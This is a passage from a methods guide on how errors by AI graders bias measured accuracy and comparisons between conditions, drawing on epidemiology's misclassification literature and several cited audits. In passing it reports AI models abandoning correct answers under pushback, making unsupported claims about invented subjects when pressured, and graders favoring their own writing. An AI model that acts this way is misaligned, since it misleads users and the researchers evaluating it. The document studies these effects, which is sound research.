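| Detect the direction with a sign test (80% chance), no false acceptances | 157 | 78 |
| The same, with one false acceptance for every four false rejections | about 320 | about 160 |
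| Measure the rate to within about 2 points | about 460 | about 860 |

I would treat the third row as the practical minimum for most audits, since few graders make no false acceptances. If 70% of the responses are correct, detecting a 5% false-acceptance rate at that minimum takes about 460 responses.

A pattern that a researcher notices only after looking at a small sample needs more caution than its p-value suggests. In Aamir and Bin Adil's 50-question pilot, the model abandoned its answer without choosing another in 5 of 24 cases under one kind of pushback and in 0 of 72 under the others. An exact test gave p < 0.001 and the pattern had a plausible explanation, but it disappeared with about four times as much data. If an audit of 100 answers seems to show that the grader grades fractions too harshly, the researcher should test that on new responses.

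### When many responses share a question

The sample sizes above assume independent responses, but marking errors cluster by question. A rough adjustment is to multiply the required number of responses by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of responses per question and r is the intraclass correlation. With eight responses per question and the correlation of 0.53 that Gupta and Joshi cite, the multiplier is 4.7, so the 160 correct answers in the table become about 750, spread over 94 questions.

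A significant sign test result can also disappear once clustering is taken into account. Suppose Grader A's 21 false rejections came from only four questions and its 2 false acceptances from two others. Counting each question once, by the direction of its net error, gives 4 to 2 and p = 0.69. The errors still lowered accuracy on this audit set, but there would be little reason to expect the same shift on new questions.

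To get confidence intervals for the error rates, the researcher can use a bootstrap that resamples whole questions. The program randomly draws as many questions as the original set has, allowing repeats, keeps all the responses to each one, and recalculates the error rates. Aamir and Bin Adil repeat this 2,000 times for their own rates and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Another option is a regression that accounts for grouped results, such as generalized estimating equations. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) uses these to test whether AI reviewers notice errors planted in manuscripts, with results grouped by planted error (145 in all).

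Responses can also cluster by model, often into very few groups. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests 25 AI graders from eight vendors and treats each vendor as one group, because models from the same vendor share training data and methods. An earlier version made a claim, since retracted, that rested on three graders from one vendor. With eight groups, *JudgeSense* uses a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier in a 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.36. Auditors whose responses come from two or three models need the same caution before applying their error rates to a new model.

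### The Korean mathematics audit

Park and colleagues see no systematic tendency in their grader's 483 disagreements with the exact checker, 351 of them lenient and 132 strict.

Taken literally, the counts don't support that. The split is 2.7 to 1, and if the 483 disagreements were independent, a sign test would put the probability of a split this uneven arising by chance at far less than one in a billion. But they are unlikely to be independent, because the responses answer only 227 questions, about 310 responses per question. A few awkward questions could account for much of the imbalance.

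The size of the shift is a better guide. The net difference is 219 responses out of the 70,431 that the program could mark, or 0.3 points, and the study's main comparisons involve differences of tens of points. Even a perfectly real shift of 0.3 points would hardly matter here. (Whether the errors fall equally on the conditions being compared is a separate check.)

Most of the 351 cases are probably the checking program's errors. When the program extracts the wrong number from a correct response, it usually rejects the response, and the audit counts the grader's acceptance as leniency. The program less often accepts an incorrect response by mistake, because the wrong number would have to match the reference answer. A program with loose extraction rules will therefore tend to make any grader look lenient.

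The agreement figures for each extraction rule fit this explanation.

| Where the program found the answer | Responses | Agreement with the grader |
|---|---|---|
| The response was only the answer | 10,483 | 99.98% |
| In a box | 34,499 | 99.95% |
| In an answer-like phrase | 13,343 | 98.89% |
| On the final line | 12,106 | 97.40% |

Even if all 20 disagreements under the first two rules were grader errors in the same direction, they would shift measured accuracy on those responses by only 0.04 points. This small maximum shift supports Park and colleagues' conclusion more strongly than the 351 to 132 split, which appears to contradict it.

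Calculating error rates from the disagreements would require knowing how many of the 70,431 answers were correct. If half were correct, the false rejection rate would be about 0.4% and the false acceptance rate about 1.0%. If 80% were correct, the rates would be about 0.2% and 2.5%. All of these rates count the program's mistakes as grader errors.

The largest gap in the audit is the 24,641 responses, 26% of the total, from which the program could not extract an answer. If the grader wrongly rejected a net 4% of them, measured accuracy over all 95,072 responses would fall by about one point. The audit does not rule this out. A person could narrow the gap by reading a random sample of these responses. If a sample of 300 contained no grading errors, the Wilson interval would put the error rate for this group below 1.3%, which limits the effect on overall accuracy to about 0.3 points.

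The audit also covers only problems with whole-number answers. The answers to the other 112 problems are fractions, expressions, decimals or lists of options, and deciding whether two fractions or expressions are equal is harder than comparing "35" with 35.

### The fire-safety law audit

Chae and colleagues found a much larger imbalance when they compared GPT-4o's marks with human marks on answers about Korean fire-safety law. The results below are percentages of all answers.

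| | Humans accept | Humans reject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o accepts | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o rejects | 10.8 | 27.1 |

Sensitivity is 61.2 / (61.2 + 10.8), or 85.0%. Specificity is 27.1 / (27.1 + 0.9), or 96.8%. The signed error is −9.9 points, and false rejections outnumber false acceptances by 12 to 1. The table gives percentages rather than counts, but even a sample of 100 would give a split of about 11 to 1, with p = 0.006. Both tests show error in the same direction here, since the grader is strict and measured accuracy is too low.

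It's less clear why GPT-4o was strict. Chae and colleagues blame underspecified answers, but they also say elsewhere that the rejected answers typically contained more detail than a short official answer. Their example fits the second explanation. Someone asked whether any part of an open-air vehicle ramp could go without fire detectors. The official answer named one exemption that might apply and advised asking the fire station. The model's answer listed every exemption in the technical standard, and GPT-4o rejected it, although the human raters accepted it.

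The example of a false acceptance is more confusing. The official answer was for a military unit to ask the Ministry of National Defense about a building's approval date, while the model's answer was to ask the fire authorities. The label means GPT-4o accepted this answer and the humans rejected it. But the explanation beside it defends the answer and criticizes GPT-4o for fixating on the missing ministry, as if GPT-4o had rejected it. We can't tell from a few hand-picked examples what causes most of the errors, so someone has to categorize and count all of them or a random sample.

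### Sorting rejected correct answers by cause

Published lists of causes are a good starting point. Xu and colleagues classified correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, including "f(x)=2x" when the reference had extra spaces, and an interval ending in ∞ when the reference had +∞. An AI grader should handle most differences like these, but it can still fail on equivalent forms. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2025), a study of AI mathematics tutors, an AI grader mismarked 25 answers (6.3%). The researchers attributed these errors to differences such as 2/4 against 0.5, "x" against "*" for multiplication, and the order of operations.

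The paper's example of a false rejection compares (3 + 6) × 2 with 3 + (6 × 2). These equal 18 and 15, so rejecting the match would have been right. It's worth recalculating both sides before calling any rejection false.

Other false rejections have more to do with the working than the answer. *SLMJury*'s graders sometimes rejected correct solutions to competition problems that used uncommon notation or an unusual derivation. In *MisconceptDialogue*, the one strict error came from an incomplete argument about a limit, although the human markers thought the student had applied the main idea correctly.

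A useful way to identify the cause is to change only the suspected feature of the response and grade it again.

| Suspected cause | Reference | Rejected response | Change to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent form | 0.75 | 6/8 | Write 0.75 |
| Extra detail | 60 km/h | 60 km/h, or about 37 mph | Remove the second value |
| Coarser wording | 60 km/h | Around 60 km/h | Remove "around" |
| Objection to the working | 60 km/h | A long or unusual derivation ending in 60 km/h | Keep only the last line |

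If the grader then accepts the response, the suspected cause is probably right. Some verdicts change between runs anyway, so the researcher should run the grader on both versions several times. If no change to the response helps, the cause may be elsewhere, such as in the parser or the reference answer.

The audit should assign each error one main cause and count faults in the pipeline, the exact checker and the reference answers separately from the grader's own mistakes. When the grader rejects an approximate answer such as "around 60" and the exact checker accepts it, the grader is wrong if the study's rules allow approximate answers, and the checker is wrong if they require a definite value.

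The researcher should publish the counts from both before and after this sorting. *Theoria*, for example, counts all 105 certified answers as correct after a generous second reading, which gave credit for answers that differed from the answer key only in convention, extraction or interpretation. Each of those decisions may be reasonable, but rereading only the apparent failures can raise the score and never lower it.

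The counts for each cause will usually be small. If 12 of Grader A's 21 false rejections involved equivalent forms, the Wilson interval for that share would be 37% to 76%. Such counts are enough to decide what to fix first, but give only a rough idea of how many errors the fix would remove.

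## How errors in one direction change a measured difference

Most studies that use an AI grader compare two or more conditions, such as two prompts, and report the difference in accuracy. If the grader lowers both accuracies by the same amount, the reported difference is still correct. But the two amounts usually differ, and then the reported difference can be too small, too large, or in the wrong direction, or it can appear when there is no real difference.

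### From true accuracy to measured accuracy

Call the true accuracy p, the false rejection rate b and the false acceptance rate a. The grader accepts a share 1 − b of the correct answers and a share a of the wrong ones, so the formula from Lee and colleagues becomes

measured accuracy = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

Subtracting p leaves the signed error, a(1 − p) − bp.

Suppose a better prompt turns one wrong answer into a correct one. The chance that the grader accepts this answer rises from a to 1 − b, so the number of accepted answers rises on average by 1 − a − b instead of 1. For Grader A, the strict grader with b = 15% and a = 3.3%, each corrected answer adds about 0.82 accepted answers on average.

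### Equal error rates shrink a difference

If a and b are the same in both conditions, this discount applies to the whole difference:

measured difference = (1 − a − b) × true difference

Grader A would measure a true difference of 10 points as 8.2 points. A true difference of zero stays at zero. The grader would reverse the sign of a difference only if a + b were greater than 1, meaning it accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones.

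Epidemiologists have known this formula since at least the 1950s, because misdiagnoses cause the same problem in a study comparing disease rates in two cities. Gullen, Bearman and Johnson (1968), in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, cite a 1956 paper by Rubin and colleagues for it. They find the result somewhat reassuring because a researcher who ignores the errors will at worst understate the difference. But the errors also make real differences harder to detect. At accuracies around 70%, a study using Grader A needs about 1.7 times as many answers as one with perfect marking to have the same chance of detecting a given difference.

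Gullen and colleagues also work out what happens when some people are in the wrong group. This can happen in AI studies if a model both marks the responses and sorts them, for example into confident and hesitant ones. With two equal groups and a 10% rate for every kind of error, the multiplier falls from 0.80 to 0.64, so a true difference of 10 points is measured as 6.4. The calculation assumes that sorting errors are unrelated to marking errors. This is doubtful if one model does both jobs from the same text, and Gullen and colleagues suspect that no simple rule holds in such cases.

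Two conditions with the same error rate can still have different numbers of errors by chance. Suppose each condition has 200 answers, 140 of them correct, and the grader rejects any correct answer with a probability of 10%. It will make about 14 false rejections per condition on average, but it could easily make 11 in one and 17 in the other, which creates a gap of three percentage points in measured accuracy. IARC's *Information bias*, a chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, warns that equal error rates shrink a measured difference only on average, so a single study may still overstate an effect. This becomes less likely as the study grows. An ordinary significance test accounts for this scatter if the answers are independent, but it doesn't account for a real difference in error rates between the conditions.

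The shrinkage rule also applies only to plain differences. If the grader never accepts wrong answers and rejects correct answers at the same rate b for both models, it multiplies both accuracies by 1 − b, so their ratio doesn't change. The ratio of their failure rates does. Suppose a new model halves the share of wrong answers, from 10% to 5%. If the grader rejects 10% of correct answers, the measured failure rates are 19% and 14.5%, so the new model appears to have removed only about a quarter of the failures.

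False acceptances distort ratios most when correct answers are rare. If two models truly solve 1% and 2% of a set of very hard problems, a false acceptance rate of 1% gives measured accuracies of 1.99% and 2.98%. The difference is still about one percentage point, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. A simulation in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* shows the same pattern. When tests missed the same share of infections in both groups and gave no false positives, the estimated odds ratio was typically 1% to 3% too high. In the scenarios with a false positive rate of 1%, it was typically 8% to 38% too high, which made the vaccine look less effective than it was.

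### Unequal error rates add to the difference

In general, each condition's measured accuracy is its true accuracy plus its signed error. For conditions 1 and 2, this gives

measured difference = true difference + (signed error in condition 1 − signed error in condition 2)

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, derives this formula for automatic scoring of model responses. Crayton credits the idea to epidemiology, citing Bross's 1954 paper on misclassification in two-by-two tables and Copeland and colleagues' 1977 paper on relative risk. Epidemiologists use the term "differential misclassification" for errors whose rates differ between groups.

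The formula also applies when the error rates are equal. If the true accuracies are 70% and 60% and the false rejection rate is 10% in both conditions, the signed errors are −7 and −6 points, so the measured difference shrinks from 10 points to 9. For this reason, Crayton notes that a grader can have identical error rates in two conditions and still shift their accuracies by different amounts.

When the grader's error rates differ between two conditions, the measured difference can be too large, too small or reversed. Suppose a study compares a prompt that asks for only a number with one that asks for full working. The grader never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects correct answers at different rates for the two prompts. Each pair in the table lists the number-only prompt first.

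| Effect on the difference | True accuracies | False rejection rates | Measured accuracies | True difference | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 70%, 70% | 5%, 20% | 66.5%, 56% | 0 | 10.5 |
| Inflated | 70%, 65% | 5%, 15% | 66.5%, 55.25% | 5 | 11.25 |
| Hidden | 80%, 75% | 10%, 4% | 72%, 72% | 5 | 0 |
| Reversed | 80%, 75% | 15%, 4% | 68%, 72% | 5 | −4 |

The spurious gap in the first row is the true accuracy times the difference in false rejection rates, 0.70 × 15 = 10.5 points. False rejection therefore distorts the measured difference most on easy questions, where there are more correct answers to reject. If only 20% of the answers were correct, the same rates would produce a gap of 3 points.

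In medicine, false positives usually matter more than missed cases. According to *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference Between Two Proportions*, most of the bias comes from the false positive rates, particularly the difference between them. This makes sense for screening, where most people don't have the disease. If 5% of people have it, raising the false positive rate by one point adds 0.95 points to the measured disease rate, while raising the rate of missed cases by one point removes only 0.05. On a test where the model gets 95% of the answers right, the effects are reversed, and a one-point increase in the false rejection rate changes the measured score 19 times as much as the same increase in the false acceptance rate.

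### Three points of sensitivity

The differences in the table are fairly large, but a much smaller one can reverse a modest effect. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) considers a company that has changed its AI support agent and wants to know whether the replies have improved. The true share of good replies has risen from 63% to 65%. The AI grader accepts 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the new version writes in a different style. The grader accepts 5% of bad replies from both versions.

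- Old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
- New version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

The company measures a loss of 0.25 points. If the grader had accepted 90% of the good replies from both versions, the company would have measured a gain of 1.7 points. The extra false rejections remove 3% of 65%, or 1.95 points, which is more than that gain. Any drop in sensitivity above about 2.6 points would have turned the measured gain into a loss.

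More data makes this worse. Schultzberg also considers a true gain of 1.6 points from a starting accuracy of 60%, with the same three-point drop in sensitivity. With 1,000 tasks per version, the measured effect has the wrong sign 58% of the time. By my calculation, that would rise to almost 99% with 100,000 tasks, because the estimate converges on the wrong value.

Schultzberg also proves that if neither error rate differs between the conditions by more than some number of points, unequal rates can't move the measured difference by more than that number, beyond the ordinary shrinkage. A three-point difference in error rates is therefore a serious problem for a study reporting a 2-point gain, but a minor one for a study reporting a 30-point gain.

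### How error rates come to differ

A grader can directly favor one condition. Schultzberg gives the example of self-preference, where a model rates its own writing more favorably than other models' writing. This bias can affect a study that compares two models and uses one of them as the grader.

Often the cause is less direct, as in IARC's example of firefighters, who get more medical screening than the general population. Doctors therefore find more of the firefighters' prostate cancers, so firefighters' risk can look higher even if it isn't. Similarly, a prompt that leads a model to finish with a clearly stated number may raise the model's measured accuracy only because the grader misses fewer of its correct answers.

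The rates can also differ because a pipeline has more than one stage. Suppose a program accepts every response that exactly matches the reference answer and sends the rest to an AI grader, which rejects 20% of the correct answers it receives. Under the number-only prompt, 90% of correct answers match exactly, so 10% reach the grader and the overall false rejection rate is 2%. Under the full-working prompt, 40% match and the overall rate is 12%. If true accuracy is 70% under both prompts, these errors create a measured gap of 7 points, even though the program and the grader apply the same rules to both.

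Crayton describes this problem for scorers that use rules on clear responses and an AI judge on ambiguous ones. If the share of responses sent to the judge changes, the overall error can change even if the error rates of the rules and the judge stay fixed. A researcher should therefore count how many responses each of them scores in each condition.

### Why a more accurate grader can do more harm

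A grader can be accurate overall and still make more errors in one condition than in the other. Yang and Wang (2026) illustrate this in *Benchmark Illusion* with a simulated study of a new antibiotic. Each of 10,000 patients receives either the new drug or a standard one, and an AI annotator reads the medical notes to decide whether the patient had a bad reaction. The true effect of the new drug is to raise the log-odds of a bad reaction by 1.0. I calculate from their settings that about 50% of patients on the new drug and about 30.3% of those on the standard drug have a bad reaction, a difference of 19.7 percentage points.

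They compare three annotators. The percentages of reported reactions below are also my calculations, with the new drug first.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Reported reactions | Difference, in points | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50.0%, 30.3% | 19.7 | 1.0 |
| 1: flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 50.0%, 36.2% | 13.8 | 0.62 |
| 2: misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% of the others | 93.6% | 37.5%, 30.0% | 7.5 | 0.37 |
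| 3: misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% of the others | 93.8% | 48.5%, 21.2% | 27.3 | 1.43 |

(The error rates given for Annotator 3 imply an accuracy of about 94.7%, a little above the reported 93.8%. This doesn't affect the comparison.)

Annotator 1 makes more than twice as many errors as Annotator 2 but changes the measured difference less, because most of its errors cancel. Half of the patients on the new drug have a reaction, so Annotator 1 wrongly adds as many reactions in that group as it misses. Among the other patients, it adds 5.9 points more than it misses, which makes the measured difference too small by 5.9 points. Annotator 2 never adds a reaction, and almost all the reactions it misses are in the new-drug group. It undercounts reactions by 12.5 points in that group and by 0.3 points in the other, so the measured difference is too small by 12.2 points.

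Annotator 3 has nearly the same accuracy as Annotator 2 but makes the opposite mistake, so it exaggerates the danger of the new drug. Its estimate is off by 0.43, only slightly more than Annotator 1's 0.38. Annotator 1's advantage is clearer when the drug has no effect. If half the patients in both groups had a reaction, Annotator 1 would on average report no difference, while Annotator 2 would report reactions in 37.5% of patients on the new drug and 49.5% of the other group, making the new drug look protective.

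Yang and Wang chose these error rates, which differ between the groups by 24 and 27 points, to illustrate the problem. If Annotator 2 missed about 12% of reactions to the new drug instead of 25%, it would distort the difference about as much as Annotator 1 does. The simulation shows that a less accurate annotator can distort the difference less than a more accurate one, but not how often this happens.

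High accuracy limits how far grading errors can shift a measured difference. If two conditions have equal numbers of answers, errors can shift the difference between them by at most twice the overall error rate. That limit is 2 percentage points for a grader that is right 99% of the time, and 23 points for Grader A, which is right 88.5% of the time. Errors reach the limit only if all those in one condition go one way and all those in the other go the opposite way. A one-sided grader can come close by making nearly all its errors in one condition. Annotator 2's errors could shift the difference by at most 12.8 points, and they shift it by 12.2.

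### Studies in which equal errors invent an effect

Equal error rates can't create a difference between two accuracies if the same grader marks every answer in both conditions. But some studies select questions by their first mark, combine several marks into one result, or compare AI-graded answers with something the grader didn't mark. In these studies, false rejections can create an effect even if they are completely random and occur at equal rates.

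To test whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, a researcher might ask it 1,000 questions, then challenge it on each answer graded correct. Suppose the model gives 700 correct answers and never changes any of them, but the grader randomly rejects 10% of correct answers each time it grades. The grader accepts 630 answers in the first round and 90% of those, or 567, in the second, so the model seems to have abandoned 63 correct answers.

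The grader also rejected 70 correct answers in the first round and would have accepted 63 of them in the second. These apparent gains would have exactly offset the apparent losses, but the researcher dropped those 70 questions. If the researcher had asked all 1,000 again, the grader would have accepted 630 answers in each round. The apparent drop is an example of regression to the mean, where cases selected for a high first measurement tend to have a lower second one.

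False acceptances add to the apparent decline. If the grader also accepts 10% of wrong answers, 30 of the 300 wrong answers enter the selected group, and only 3 of those 30 pass again. The grader then accepts 570 of the 660 selected answers in the second round, a decline of 13.6%.

A model that has just been challenged will probably word its reply differently, so a new grading mistake can cause a decline even if the model repeats its answer. A neutral follow-up, such as asking the model to repeat its answer, is therefore a fairer baseline than the first round. If the grader is equally strict on both kinds of reply, the decline after the neutral follow-up estimates how much of the decline after the challenge comes from grading.

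Some researchers ask each question five times and count the model as consistent only if all five answers are correct. If the model is always right but the grader randomly rejects 5% of correct answers, all five answers pass with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the model would appear to fail on about 23% of the questions.

| False rejection rate | Average measured accuracy | All 5 answers accepted | All 10 answers accepted |
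|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% |

In this example, the grader causes all the inconsistency, but a reader who sees an average accuracy of 95% and a consistency of 77% might conclude that the model is usually right but unreliable. The effect is smaller if the errors cluster by question. If the grader always rejected the answers to the same 5% of questions and made no other mistakes, consistency would be 95%. Real graders probably fall between these extremes.

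False acceptances have a similar effect when a researcher counts a question as solved if at least one of five answers is correct. A model that is always wrong would appear to solve 23% of the questions if the grader randomly accepted 5% of its answers.

**Comparing AI-graded answers with exactly scored ones.** Suppose a model's true accuracy on a set of questions is 80%, whether they are asked as multiple choice or free text. A program scores the multiple-choice answers without error, but an AI grader rejects 15% of the correct free-text answers. The measured accuracies are then 80% and 68%. The grader's errors create the whole 12-point difference, which a reader could mistake for an effect of removing the options. The difference appears even if the grader's error rate is the same for every free-text answer, because the multiple-choice scores contain no grading error to offset it.

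One-sided grading errors can also change the measured difference between a model's accuracy and its stated confidence. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for each answer and 90% of its answers are correct, its confidence matches its accuracy. If the grader rejects 10% of the correct answers, the measured accuracy is 81%, and the model appears overconfident by 9 points. Comparing an AI-graded score with a human baseline, or with a published score from a different grader, carries the same risk.

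When the same model measures two things, a mistake that affects both measurements can create a correlation between them. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (Gautheron, Kidd and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in recordings of children, the correlation between one child's speech and that of other children was 0.39 when a program labeled the speakers and −0.01 when people did. An AI grader could cause the same problem in a study of whether correct answers come with clear explanations. If it marks down long responses for both correctness and clarity, the two marks will be correlated even if correctness and clarity are unrelated.

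## Testing whether a finding comes from the grader

Suppose a study uses an AI grader to mark every answer and reports that asking a model to show its working lowers its accuracy by 8 points. The model may really do worse, or the grader may reject more correct answers when they come with a page of working. A researcher can use four tests to tell which explanation is right.

| Test | What a pass means | What a failure means |
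|---|---|---|
| Re-estimate the effect on numeric questions with the exact checker | The grader did not create the effect on those questions | Part of the effect comes from the marking, and someone must read the disagreements to see whether the grader or the checker is at fault |
| Compare the grader's error rates between conditions | Any difference in the rates is too small to produce the effect | The grader could have produced some or all of the effect |
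| Have an independent grader, or people who don't know the condition, mark the same responses | The effect does not depend on one grader's own mistakes | At least one of the two sets of marks distorts the effect |
| Keep the content fixed and change only the feature suspected of misleading the grader | That feature does not explain the effect | The feature misleads the grader, by an amount that depends on how often it appears in each condition |

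The audit already supplies the checker's marks and the error rates. Re-marking and rewriting responses take more work, but they can also be used on answers that no program can mark. Any of these tests can be inconclusive, and they often are when samples are small.

### Re-estimating the effect with the exact checker

The researcher calculates the effect twice on the same numeric responses, once from the grader's marks and once from the checker's. For the study of shown working, the results might look like this.

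| | Number only | Full working | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by the AI grader | 68% | 60% | −8 |
| Accuracy by the exact checker | 70% | 69% | −1 |
| Signed error, in points | −2 | −9 | −7 |

If the checker is right, seven of the eight points come from the grader. That figure needs its own confidence interval, which the researcher can get by bootstrapping over whole questions.

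The two effects can differ slightly and still pass the test, because grading errors shrink a measured difference even when the error rates are equal. The test fails if the gap between the effects is clearly larger than that shrinkage.

The checker can also treat the conditions differently, as happened when training changed the format of a Qwen3 model's answers. The researcher should therefore compare the checker's coverage between conditions and read the cases where it disagrees with the grader before blaming the grader.

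The effect measured with the AI grader and the effect measured with a fixed rule must come from the same responses. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models 60 graduate economics problems, with and without a red herring, meaning an irrelevant passage that leaves the correct answer unchanged. The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. A fixed rule marked 7,434 of the responses, and an AI grader marked the other 37,968. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points among the responses marked by the rule and by 10.3 points among those marked by the grader.

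The 11-point gap is weak evidence about the grader in either direction, although Akimitsu argues that a lenient or confused grader would have produced the opposite pattern. The rule took short answers that it could compare safely, and the grader took answers that were longer or needed interpretation. The gap may exist because the red herring does more damage on problems with short answers. If the grader had also marked the 7,434 responses, the two effects could be compared.

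### Comparing error rates by condition

To rule out the grader as the source of a 5-point finding, the researcher has to show that both error rates differ between the conditions by less than 5 points. This follows from Schultzberg's limit on the distortion from unequal error rates.

Comparing the grader's false rejection rates between two conditions takes a fairly large audit. If the rate is 5% in both conditions, the 95% margin of error on the difference falls below 5 percentage points at about 150 independent correct answers per condition, but getting it below 2 points takes more than 900. A small audit can miss a difference large enough to matter, so a nonsignificant result does not show that the rates are similar.

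Crayton ran into this problem in a study of whether language models make things up under pressure. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, under six prompts. One prompt neutrally asked the model to reconsider, and another insisted that the invented film or person was real. An automatic pipeline then labeled each response by whether it made an unsupported claim about the invented subject, using rules for clear responses and a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, for ambiguous ones.

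In this study, a positive is an unsupported claim rather than a correct answer, so a false positive is a response that the pipeline wrongly labels as making such a claim. False positives make the model look worse, as false rejections do in an accuracy test.

Another language model, Mistral Large 3, produced the reference labels, and a second, MiniMax M3, labeled some of the same responses. No person labeled any of them. The error rates therefore measure how the pipeline differs from Mistral's labels, which may be wrong.

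Crayton compared the pipeline with Mistral on 288 responses, 48 for each prompt. The pooled F1 score was 0.916. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the pipeline's positives that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The false positive rates varied widely, even though an F1 above 0.9 would usually convince readers that a grader works.

| Prompt | False positives | Rate | 95% interval | Signed error, in points |
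|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 7 of 21 | 33.3% | 17.2% to 54.6% | +14.6 |
| Confidence | 5 of 28 | 17.9% | 7.9% to 35.6% | +10.4 |
| Existence | 3 of 32 | 9.4% | 3.2% to 24.2% | +4.2 |
| Authority | 1 of 20 | 5.0% | 0.9% to 23.6% | +2.1 |
| Neutral | 1 of 25 | 4.0% | 0.7% to 19.5% | +2.1 |
| Soft cue | 1 of 38 | 2.6% | 0.5% to 13.5% | −4.2 |

A test of whether all six rates could be equal gave p = 0.105, so the differences might be due to chance. But Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between two prompts would take about 292 relevant responses for each, and this audit had only 20 to 38, so its result is inconclusive. The signed errors imply that the pipeline overstates the difference between the confidence and neutral prompts by about 8 points, which makes that difference a good one to check next.

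F1 also depends heavily on which responses are audited. The same pipeline scored an F1 of 0.669 on a separate set of 550 responses chosen to include many difficult ones. Difficult cases help find faults, but their error rates don't represent those for the study's ordinary responses.

Crayton also had Claude Sonnet 5 label the 288 responses. It made ten false positives in total, compared with the pipeline's 18, and only one under the spontaneous prompt, where the pipeline had made seven. This suggests that the high rate under that prompt is specific to the pipeline. But Claude was one of the six models in the study, so it was labeling some of its own answers.

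### Marking the same responses again

A researcher can check the finding directly by having someone else mark the responses to the same questions in every condition, then calculating the effect again. The new markers should not know the hypothesis or see the first marks. If possible, they should not know the condition either, although the working shown in a response may reveal it.

Crayton recommends deciding in advance whether a pass requires the two effects to be similar in size or only to have the same sign, and how far apart they may be. Otherwise, a researcher who sees an effect shrink by half can still call it confirmed.

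**One contrast shrank from 9.3 points to 2.3.** Crayton used 300 matched cases for this test, 50 per model, each pairing one model with one question. Every case had four follow-up prompts, and both Mistral and MiniMax labeled all 1,200 responses. The certainty prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. The confidence prompt also stated that the invented subject existed and asked for an unhedged answer. The table gives differences in the rate of unsupported claims, in percentage points.

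| Comparison | Pipeline | Mistral (95% interval) | MiniMax | Pipeline minus Mistral (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty minus neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 | +7.0 (+1.3 to +12.8) |
| Confidence minus neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +10.7 | +4.3 (+0.3 to +8.5) |
| Confidence minus "assume it exists" | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 | +0.3 (−3.3 to +4.0) |

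Telling a model that it surely knows the answer raises unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the pipeline's labels, but by only 2.3 points according to Mistral's. The interval for Mistral's estimate includes zero, but it also includes a rise of 7 points, so the prompt may still have an effect. The interval in the last column excludes zero, which indicates that the pipeline overstates this comparison relative to Mistral.

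The other two comparisons had the same sign under both raters. The effect of the confidence prompt shrank but remained positive, and the difference of about −16 points barely changed.

The two raters disagreed on 57 of the 1,200 labels (4.75%), so Crayton also calculated how many labels would have to change to erase each result. Changing seven of the 600 labels in the certainty comparison would erase the remaining 2.3-point difference. Erasing the confidence effect would take 21 changes, and erasing the largest difference would take 50. If the rate under each prompt could be wrong by 5 points, only the largest difference would certainly keep its sign.

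That comparison can keep its sign and still not be meaningful, because the two prompts set different tasks, and better grading can't fix that. A prompt that tells the model to assume the subject exists invites a hypothetical answer, so a made-up detail is no longer the same kind of failure. The same problem would arise on numeric questions if one prompt asked for an estimate and the other for an exact value.

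Crayton also tried to avoid needing the matched labels by using the pipeline's error rates from the 288-response audit to correct its figures. For the confidence prompt, this reduced the effect from +11.3 points to +3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Mistral's direct labels gave +7.0, so the correction went in the right direction but too far, and the interval is too wide to support any conclusion.

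The interval is wide because the correction relies on very few errors. The pipeline made 5 false positives in 28 relevant responses under the confidence prompt. With 4 false positives, the corrected effect would have been about 5.6 points, and with 6 it would have been about 0.5 points.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* reports that a rule for adjusting a language model's stated confidence looked better when a strict program marked the answers, but human marking reversed the result. The confidence a model states in its answers is often inaccurate, so researchers use such rules to adjust it, for example by lowering 100% to 72%. They compare rules by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the truth (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), where a lower score is better.

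The researchers used exact text matching to fit several rules, choose one for each combination of model and dataset, and score the chosen rules on new questions. After they froze all the predictions and choices, two people labeled the test answers, and a third settled disagreements. Among the 141 answers that people judged correct or incorrect, exact matching had rejected 48 correct answers (42% of the correct ones) and accepted no incorrect answers.

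The chosen rules scored 0.239 better than the model's unadjusted confidence when answers were graded by exact match, but 0.103 worse (interval 0.033 to 0.166) when they were graded by humans. The answers and confidence figures were the same in both comparisons.

For example, one correct answer didn't match the reference wording. The model's stated confidence was 1.00, and an adjusted rule gave 0.72.

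| Mark | Squared gap at 1.00 | Squared gap at 0.72 | Better figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (people) | 0 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Incorrect (exact match) | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Each false rejection, where the grader marks a correct answer wrong, favors whichever rule is less confident in that answer. All 48 errors were false rejections, so their effects mostly added up instead of canceling out. Exact matching also put the models' accuracy at 48% when it was 82%, and a rule fitted to those grades will lower the confidence of many correct answers. The same kind of error on the test questions then made the lower confidence look justified.

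If a system kept only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, it would keep 57 fewer correct answers per 100 under the chosen rules than with the unadjusted confidence, but only 8 fewer wrong ones.

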